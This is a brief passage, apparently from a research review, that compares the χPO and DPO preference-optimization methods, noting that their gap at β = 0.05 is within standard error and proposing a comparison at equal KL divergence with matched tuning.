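χPO was much less sensitive to weak regularization and long training. At β = 0.05 and one epoch, which Huang and colleagues consider a standard setup for DPO, the difference of 0.7 points is smaller than either method's standard error. The same β also gives χPO a stronger penalty than DPO, and χPO had two extra settings to tune. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, with similar tuning for both, would test more directly whether the χ² penalty moves the policy towards better responses or only keeps it closer to the reference.
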